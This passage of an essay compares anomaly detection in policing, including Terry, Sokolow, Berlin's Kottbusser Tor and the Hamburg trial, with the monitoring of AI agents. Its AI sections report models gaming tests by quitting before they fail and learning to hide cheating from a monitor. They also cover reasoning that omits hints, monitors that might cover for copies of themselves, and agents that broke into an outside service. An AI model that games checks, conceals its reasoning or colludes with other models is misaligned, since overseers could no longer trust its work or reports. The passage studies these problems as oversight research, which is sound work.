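Detective McFadden could not say exactly what first drew his attention to the men, testifying that they "didn't look right to me at the time". The Court did not hold this against him, because he relied on what he saw over the next ten minutes or so. *Terry* therefore fits the argument for flagging unusual behavior quite well. McFadden watched the men because of a vague impression, and he learned specific facts by watching them. In addition, the men were scouting, which a list of forbidden acts would have missed.

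The rarity of a behavior can be one of the facts that support suspicion. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), agents at Honolulu airport stopped a man who had paid $2,100 in cash for two tickets to Miami and had checked no luggage. The Supreme Court found the stop lawful, partly because few people in Honolulu would travel for 20 hours to spend 48 hours in Miami in July. The Court also considered that Miami was a known source of illegal drugs. Smuggling would explain such a short, expensive trip better than tourism would.

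Unusual behavior can thus meet the standard if someone can say what is unusual about it and why a crime would explain it. A score of 0.65 doesn't provide either. An alert could describe the behavior, such as a man walking up to the same side door eleven times in ten minutes, and an officer who confirmed this on the footage might be able to explain why it suggests a crime. An officer could also report that the woman outside the town hall has stood in one place for fifteen minutes looking at her phone, but those facts don't suggest a crime.

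In one French case, the software reported someone entering a railway tunnel closed to the public. An SNCF operator saw the offense live on the camera and called railway security. The official report names the operator as the observer and doesn't mention the software because, according to the Comité d'évaluation, a human had made the observation. This is how the fourth step should work, since the case against the trespasser rests on what the operator saw and would be just as strong without the alert. But someone who wanted to challenge the use of the software would not learn from the report that it had played a part.

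Berlin's police do not have to meet the American standard. At Kottbusser Tor, they can check anyone without specific grounds, so an officer there can act on an alert without being able to say what the person did. Near a guarded building, they need facts suggesting that someone plans crimes against buildings of that kind, and the check must be necessary because of the general threat or because of signs about the person being checked.

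### Reading an agent's reasons

A reviewer of an AI agent has much more information than an officer watching a street camera feed, because the trajectory includes the user's instruction, every action and usually the agent's written reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can be very useful to a reviewer trying to recognize cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another that was learning to program. The programming model had found two ways to pass tests without solving the tasks, one of which was to make the program quit before the tests could fail. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 percent of these cheats, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95 percent, because the model often wrote there that it was going to cheat.

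A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

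Training can make this worse. When Baker and colleagues penalized their model for writing about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. But OpenAI researchers said in 2026 that their newer models seemed largely unable to control what they write in their reasoning, so a plan to evade the monitor would probably show up there. These findings are compatible because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down but may need to write to work out a complicated plan.

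An AI agent's written reasoning is better evidence of guilt than of innocence. If the agent writes that it will copy passwords and hide the copy, a reviewer needs little more evidence, but the reviewer still has to compare a harmless explanation with the agent's actions.

Take the agent that opened the password file while correcting the date format on invoices. Its reasoning says that the test fails because it can't reach the database, and that the connection settings should be in this file. The reviewer can check several things:

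- whether the test reported a connection error before the agent opened the file
- whether the file really contains the connection settings
- whether the agent later used a password for anything besides the test
- whether any later command sent the contents elsewhere

If the error came before the agent opened the file, and the agent used only the test's own connection, the evidence supports the explanation. If the test failed because of a misplaced slash in a date, the explanation is false, though the agent may have misread the error. The reviewer could then run the task again with a working database connection. If the agent still opened the file, its behavior would need a different explanation.

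The reviewer may still be unable to tell why the agent opened the file, because an agent that opened it for no good reason and then did nothing with it leaves almost the same log as one that opened it by mistake. But the reviewer doesn't have to settle which happened. The passwords are now in the log, where more people and programs can read them, so the company should change them either way.

### A model that reviews its own kind

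People can't read tens of millions of runs this way, so at OpenAI a model reads nearly all of them first. The more serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The model used in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking, belonged to the same family as the agents it monitored.

A model with hidden aims might not report a copy of itself. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge this risk and say they need to test for it. For now, they prefer to use their most capable models as monitors, partly because the misconduct they mostly see is overeagerness to finish the task, which gives a monitor no reason to cover for the agent. They also have other models, including older ones, read each run.

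A monitor can make the same mistake as the agent it watches, even if it isn't biased in the agent's favor. Claude Opus 4.6 described looking up a coding test's official solution as routine investigation until researchers told it about the exploit. If an agent and its monitor both shared that view, the agent would look up the solution and the monitor would not flag it. Using an older model from the same company as the monitor may not help much, because it learned from similar data. A model from another company might help somewhat more.

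A company can test for both problems by planting runs it knows are bad. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues proposed a version of this in *AI Control* (2023), where they had GPT-4 check code written by another copy of GPT-4 and mixed in programs with known hidden flaws. To protect its copy without being caught, a monitor would have to pass the copy's flaws while reporting the planted ones, which is difficult if the two look alike. The test depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones, and it will miss blind spots that the testers share with the models.

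Automation bias also applies to the human reviewers, who receive a case only after a capable model has labeled it serious and summarized it in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes people trust a machine more than they should, though none of the studies it covers has tested this. OpenAI's reviewers get about seven alerts of moderate severity a day, which leaves time for precautions that would be impractical in a busy control room. They could read the log and write down their own verdict before opening the model's summary. They could also receive a few unflagged runs each day without being told which ones they are, which would show how often they see misconduct in such runs.

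## How a flag becomes a penalty for being unusual

The fifth step of the argument is that a flag alone does little harm to innocent people. This is true for the woman waiting outside the Berlin town hall as long as the officer dismisses the alarm. Most flags are probably dismissed. The harm comes when a flag leads to further action, and when people change their behavior to avoid being flagged.

### Who felt watched on Hansaplatz

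In 2025, Philipp Knopp's team studied how the Hamburg trial had affected people on Hansaplatz by interviewing senior police officers, social workers and other people on the square. Knopp summarized the results for the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin in June 2026. Such interviews can show what kinds of behavior the software flagged and how people felt about it, but not how common either was.

The officers said the software flagged couples hugging, children kicking footballs, people with strollers and people who lay down on the ground. On Hansaplatz, the last group consists largely of homeless people. Even sitting with dangling legs apparently set off unwanted alerts. Little of this is unusual on a city square, but the software was meant to detect assaults and flagged movements that resembled them. Knopp added that there is no information yet on how the software treats people with disabilities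 or mental illness. This matters because one widely used research dataset counts wheelchair users among its anomalies.

People who did not think the police were mainly watching them, or who hoped to gain in disputes over the use of Hansaplatz, tended to approve of the cameras. Others felt constantly watched and suspected. Homeless people and other marginalized groups use the square as a refuge, so they can't avoid the cameras as easily as people who can take another street to the station.

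Some people stayed away anyway, according to the social workers. This makes social work harder, because it depends on a fixed place where clients know they can meet someone. Knopp stressed that the cameras were not the only cause, since the authorities had taken many measures on the square. Berlin's police chief, Barbara Slowik Meisel, told the same hearing that crime had fallen at monitored places in other German cities, but that video is never the only measure there either. Because the cameras were combined with other measures, it is hard to tell how much they contributed to people staying away from the square or to the fall in crime elsewhere.

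The software itself does create one problem. Hamburg now allows the police to train it on footage from the square, so footage of anyone who goes there may be used for training. A social worker complained to Knopp's team about constant training on the square. Knopp warned that people who feel like test subjects may lose trust in the police.

Knopp calls such costs "data sacrifices" in *Data Sacrifices and Purification*, an abstract for a conference talk. They include the training data, the software's systematic errors, changes in how the police work and new laws that encroach on civil liberties. A false alert about a homeless man may help engineers train the software to ignore people who lie down, which would spare others later. But the man did not volunteer, and the software flagged him because he lives where the cameras are.

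### Lying down and sitting still

*Verdrängung der Schwächsten* (Baack and Schwarzbeck, 2026) reports an official answer to a question from the Green Party, which says the software at Kottbusser Tor should detect fights, assaults and people who are helpless or lying on the ground. The police recorded about 3,400 offenses in the area in 2025, including 461 assaults. Lying down is not an offense, but the police want to find people who have had an accident, and an alert could save the life of someone who collapses there on a cold night. But most people who lie on the ground at Kottbusser Tor are homeless, so many of these alerts will probably be about someone who is asleep.

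A drug user who calls himself "Dude" and was once homeless for four years pointed out a man in a sleeping bag to the two reporters. He said the police would not normally bother the man, but that when someone calls them, the homeless person always ends up as the culprit. This is one man's experience, but it is directly relevant to step five. An alert does the sleeping man almost no harm if the officer only looks at the screen, but Dude does not trust the police to stop there.

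A check can also uncover offenses the software cannot recognize. The 2025 figures include 560 drug offenses and 300 violations of residence law. A false alert about an accident can end in a charge if an officer goes to see whether a man on the ground needs help and then asks for his papers.

Dude said the software would at most make people move one street further on. A study of crack use for Berlin's health administration similarly found that repressive measures mainly shift the drug scene from place to place. In March 2026, the city's interior administration conceded that people of interest to the police were moving into side streets to escape surveillance at Kottbusser Tor. The software went live seven months later, so it may add to this movement but did not start it.

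The operator can decide which people on the ground the software flags. Markus Müller told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that the Mannheim system masks green areas because some people want to lie there to sunbathe. Berlin could also mask a place where people regularly sleep, but the software would then miss an overdose there.

When looking for abandoned objects, France's software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still for objects, and the Comité d'évaluation names homeless people in particular. In railway stations, this could happen to people sitting next to their luggage. The software also failed to detect some owners of suitcases because they were sitting down or wore clothes the color of the floor. A guard who opens an alert will see at once that the object is a person, so a single mistake leads to no more than a glance. But someone who spends the whole day in the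 station will be checked this way many times, unlike passengers who keep moving.

The committee found no case of an operator using the software to discriminate, but it called the risk real. It warned that someone could exploit this error to target homeless people. France's Défenseure des droits, an independent official who defends people's rights, said software might mistake disabled people's essential equipment for forbidden objects. She also noted that the short list of permitted targets helps prevent discrimination.

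Camera logs from 2026 show that police in the United States ran searches under the label "loitering", which does not specify what the person did. The Supreme Court struck down Chicago's loitering ordinance in *Morales* partly because it left so much to the officer's judgment. But police can search camera records without charging anyone, so they can still base a search on a category that might fail in court.

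### Hassle

The law professor Jane Bambauer proposed a way to measure what police methods cost the innocent. In *Hassle* (2015), she defines hassle as the chance that an innocent person will experience a search or seizure:

hassle = innocent people searched or stopped / all innocent people

Hassle is a kind of false-positive rate, but it counts people and police stops instead of scenes and alerts. It can rise even if precision stays the same. Suppose officers in a town with 100,000 innocent residents search four people a month and find weapons on three of them. New software then lets them search 400 people and find weapons on 300. Precision is still 75 percent, but the officers now search 100 innocent people a month instead of one, so hassle rises from 0.001 to 0.1 percent of innocent residents.

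Courts usually ask how strong the suspicion against a person was, which is closer to precision. Bambauer argues that they should also keep hassle low, because cheap new methods can lead to many more searches, even if each one meets the standard of suspicion. Traditional police work kept hassle low partly because it was slow. She does not oppose the new methods, which she thinks could be fairer and more accurate than the old ones. At Kottbusser Tor, the police may check people without specific grounds, so the strength of suspicion does not limit the number of checks. Knowing the hassle would be especially useful there.

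A low average rate of checks can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose 50,000 innocent people use a square every day, and 50 of them live there. Alerts lead officers to check 20 innocent people a day, or 1 in 2,500, but 18 of those checked are among the 50 who live in the square.

| | People | Checks per day | Daily hassle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50,000 | 20 | 0.04% |
| People who live on the square | 50 | 18 | 36% |
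| Everyone else | 49,950 | 2 | 0.004% |

If the officers pick 18 of the 50 at random every day, a given resident of the square has about a 4 percent chance (0.64⁷) of getting through a week without a check. A passerby could cross the square daily for decades before an officer checked them.

The measure leaves out everything short of a stop, so it doesn't count the woman outside the town hall, people who feel constantly watched, or people who no longer come to the square. In an interview with Kurz (2026), *Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet*, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objects that people are losing the ability to use public space anonymously. If she is right, that loss affects everyone on the square, whether or not an officer approaches them.

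### Approval in Mannheim

Müller told the hearing that around 84 to 85 percent of people surveyed in Mannheim supported the system. He leads the project and did not name the surveys, but the figure is plausible. The French committee's survey also found that most people were in favor, though some worried about safeguards. The committee found no signs that the cameras had discouraged people from going places, and its survey suggested that the great majority of passengers had not changed their trips.

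Müller explains the approval by saying that practically everyone who is attacked wants the attack to stop as quickly as possible. This applies to homeless people too. Dude told the reporters that people at Kottbusser Tor get robbed, and someone who sleeps outdoors is more exposed to violence than someone on the way home. A fair assessment has to weigh these benefits against the unnecessary checks.

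The surveys are good evidence that step five holds for most people. In the invented example, 49,950 of the 50,000 people on the square are almost never checked. But even if the other 50 all objected, approval would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. Schwarzbeck (2025), in *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen*, visited the monitored places in Mannheim and formed a much less favorable view.

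People can also approve of a system in general but dislike being monitored by it themselves. At Kottbusser Tor, Schwarzbeck pointed out the cameras on the opposite wall to four men in their mid-twenties who were drinking beer outside a shop. They were surprised and annoyed, and one wanted the police to ask before filming him. The signs about the cameras are only slightly larger than letter paper and do not mention that the police may use the footage for training.

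### Isolating an agent within minutes

Alerts about AI agents can lead to action much faster. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* advises companies to have software isolate an agent within minutes once its behavior departs from its baseline by more than a set amount. The software first saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations for investigators. It then withdraws the agent's access rights and alerts other programs that depend on the agent, so they can switch to a safe fallback. AWS considers it a mistake to wait for a person to isolate the agent, because the agent could continue for hours.

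Under AWS's recommendations, software can isolate an agent on its own, before a person looks, but more than one person should authorize the agent's return. AWS also wants staff to be able to override the software. Berlin's police law, by contrast, requires a person to look before the police may act.

There are good reasons to isolate flagged agents first and investigate later. After the alert of 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue, and the company's agents broke into Hugging Face the next month. Isolating the agents might have prevented the break-in. An agent can also do far more in ten minutes than a person in a public square, and if the alert was wrong, the company can restore the agent from its saved state.

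The threshold still has to be strict. Suppose a company runs 200 agents and measures five things about each one every hour, such as data volume and error rate. That makes 24,000 measurements a day. If the software isolated an agent whenever a measurement was among the most unusual 1 percent, it would do so about 240 times a day even if no agent misbehaved. With a threshold of one in 100,000, it would wrongly isolate an agent about every four days.

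These mistakes would affect some kinds of work more than others. An accounting agent whose baseline comes from four weeks in October will look very unusual during the annual closing of the books, when it reads ten times as much data. If the software isolates the agent on the last day for paying suppliers, the harm falls on the suppliers, who get their money late.

### Restricting the person behind the agent

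A company that provides AI models can also respond to an alert by restricting the user. It might lower the account's limits, demand proof of identity or close the account. If someone is using an agent to steal passwords, restricting the account is more effective than stopping a single run, because the user could start another.

But this raises the same problem as in the square, because some people who use AI in unusual ways are doing nothing wrong. A computer security teacher asks agents to break into practice machines all day. Someone who controls the computer by voice because of a disability may send commands in an unusual rhythm. A learned-baseline detector could flag both people, who may depend on the service for work or daily life.

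A provider could apply Bambauer's measure to these users by publishing the share of innocent customers whose accounts it restricted by mistake, and could check whether those customers had anything in common. The legal protection is harder to extend to them, because the American cases on vague laws and police stops limit what the state may do, while a customer's rights against a company depend mostly on the contract and on consumer and discrimination law.

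### A price on improbable actions

Developers can also train a model to avoid what it did in flagged runs, as Alibaba's team did after the ROME incident when it built training scenarios from problems in its logs. This training penalizes harm if a reviewer has confirmed the misconduct, but if developers rely on a detector's unreviewed alerts, it penalizes any improbable behavior, harmful or not. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide misconduct rather than stop it.

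One common training method penalizes improbable behavior without any monitor. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. The training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π(a) is the probability that the model in training takes action a, π_ref(a) is the probability that the reference model takes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

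KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π_ref(a))

Suppose training raises the probability of one action from 0.001 to 0.5. That action contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001), or about 3.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The combined probability of the other actions falls from 0.999 to 0.5, which subtracts about 0.35 and leaves a total of roughly 2.8 nats. With β = 0.1, the model loses 0.28 points of reward. The penalty is the same whether the action is fraud or a better proof, because the formula contains only probabilities.

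An unusual action can still become likely under the penalty if its reward is high enough. The best balance between reward and penalty gives each action a probability proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(reward/β). If the alternatives all have the same reward, an action with reference probability p reaches a probability of 0.5 only if its reward is β × ln((1 − p)/p) higher than theirs. The table shows this difference for β = 0.1.

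| Probability under the reference model | Extra reward needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38 |

If a correct proof earns 1 point and a failed attempt 0, a method that the reference model would try once in a thousand attempts ends up with a probability of about 96 percent. An equally correct method that it would try once in a million attempts ends up at about 2 percent.

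Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make a strong case for such caution in *Correlated Proxies*. Developers can rarely reward exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy for it, such as passing tests. They know the proxy correlates with the real goal only for the kinds of behavior the reference model shows. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a decent proxy for good driving as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A program that maximizes average speed may learn to block an on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic fast while the cars behind it wait.

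Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the real result improves:

real gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference model, r is the correlation between proxy and real reward under that model, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new behavior has moved from the reference model's. With r = 0.8, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.6. If χ² is 0.25, the proxy has to improve by more than 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any real improvement. If χ² is 25, it has to improve by more than 0.6 × 5 = 3. So developers have reason to demand better evidence for improbable behavior even if they don't think it is bad. Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations that the new and reference models get into, because the usual KL penalty compares only their choices of actions.

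The penalty does little, however, to prevent harm that remains rare. If training raises the probability of fraud from 0.001 to 0.01, the divergence is only about 0.014 nats, which lowers the model's reward by 0.0014 points at β = 0.1. Over ten million runs, that rise in probability would mean 100,000 frauds instead of 10,000. The penalty also discourages the new model from dropping the reference model's bad habits. If the reference model had learned to cheat, as many agents in Vaid's teams did, training would penalize the new model for becoming honest. Developers who want to prevent fraud therefore still have to recognize it and penalize it in the reward.

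### Removing the rarest 5 percent

Penalizing rare behavior can have a cumulative effect if an operator keeps updating the baseline. Suppose a detector flags the rarest 5 percent of behavior, and all of it disappears. People flagged on a square might stay away, and a company's developers might train an agent to stop the flagged behavior. The operator then fits a new baseline to the remaining behavior and again flags the rarest 5 percent. After n such rounds, 0.95ⁿ of the original behavior remains.

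| Rounds | Share of original behavior excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

None of this behavior has to be harmful. Suppose walking speeds in a public square follow a bell curve with an average of 1.3 meters per second and a standard deviation of 0.2. In the first round, the detector flags people slower than about 0.9 or faster than about 1.7 meters per second. By the tenth round, it flags anyone slower than about 1.13 or faster than about 1.47. An old man who walks at 1.1 meters per second was well within the normal range at the start but is now flagged as too slow, although his pace has not changed.

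This is a worst case. If only half of the flagged behavior disappears each round, ten rounds exclude 22 percent. The cycle also depends on flagging a fixed share of cases, which always leaves someone to flag, however alike people have become. With a fixed density threshold, the first round would remove everything below it, and the detector would flag nothing more until new behavior appeared.

Updating the baseline can also keep harmful behavior from being flagged. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's runs contain the same cheat, which is common enough to look normal, while the rarest runs are odd but honest. Ten rounds of removing the rarest runs eliminate 40 percent of all runs but none of the cheats, so the share of runs with the cheat rises from 10 to about 17 percent. Even if the operator removes nothing, a slowly spreading cheat can become part of an adaptive baseline.

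An operator can reduce both problems by removing only what a reviewer has confirmed as harmful and by keeping an early baseline for comparison. Berlin is taking a step in this direction. Oliver Türpe of the Berlin police expects further training to use only alerts that officers have rated. Officers can then correct the software when it flags a sleeping man, but if they often send patrols, they may train it to keep flagging him. Their ratings can't correct it for assaults it missed, because footage that triggers no alert never reaches the training data.

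### Who bears the cost

When a false alert on a street leads to a check, the innocent person bears most of the harm. They lose time and may have to empty their pockets in public. The benefits go mainly to other people, since most of those who cross the square are a little safer with almost no inconvenience. This explains why the surveys and the complaints can both be right.

False alarms about an AI agent delay work and take up staff time at the company that set the threshold, so the company has a reason to correct a detector that raises too many. A police force has a weaker reason, since it pays for wasted patrols but not for the time of the people it checks. A company's false alarms can also harm others, as with the suppliers who were paid late or the customer whose account was closed.

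The agent itself has no legal rights that a false alert could violate. A company may stop it on a hunch, read everything it has written and isolate it for months without giving a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether some AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Even if some systems do, isolation would probably harm an agent less than detention harms a person, because the company can save the agent's state and let it continue later, while a detained person can't get the lost time back. A company can therefore reasonably isolate agents on evidence that would be far too weak to justify stopping someone in a public square.

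Training a model on false alerts has no close equivalent on the street. A police check may lead someone to avoid Kottbusser Tor, but that person is still able to lie down or walk slowly. Training changes how the model behaves in every copy, for everyone who uses it. It is also harder to notice. Someone stopped by the police knows about it and can complain, while a mathematician whose model no longer tries an unusual proof will probably never find out that it once could have.
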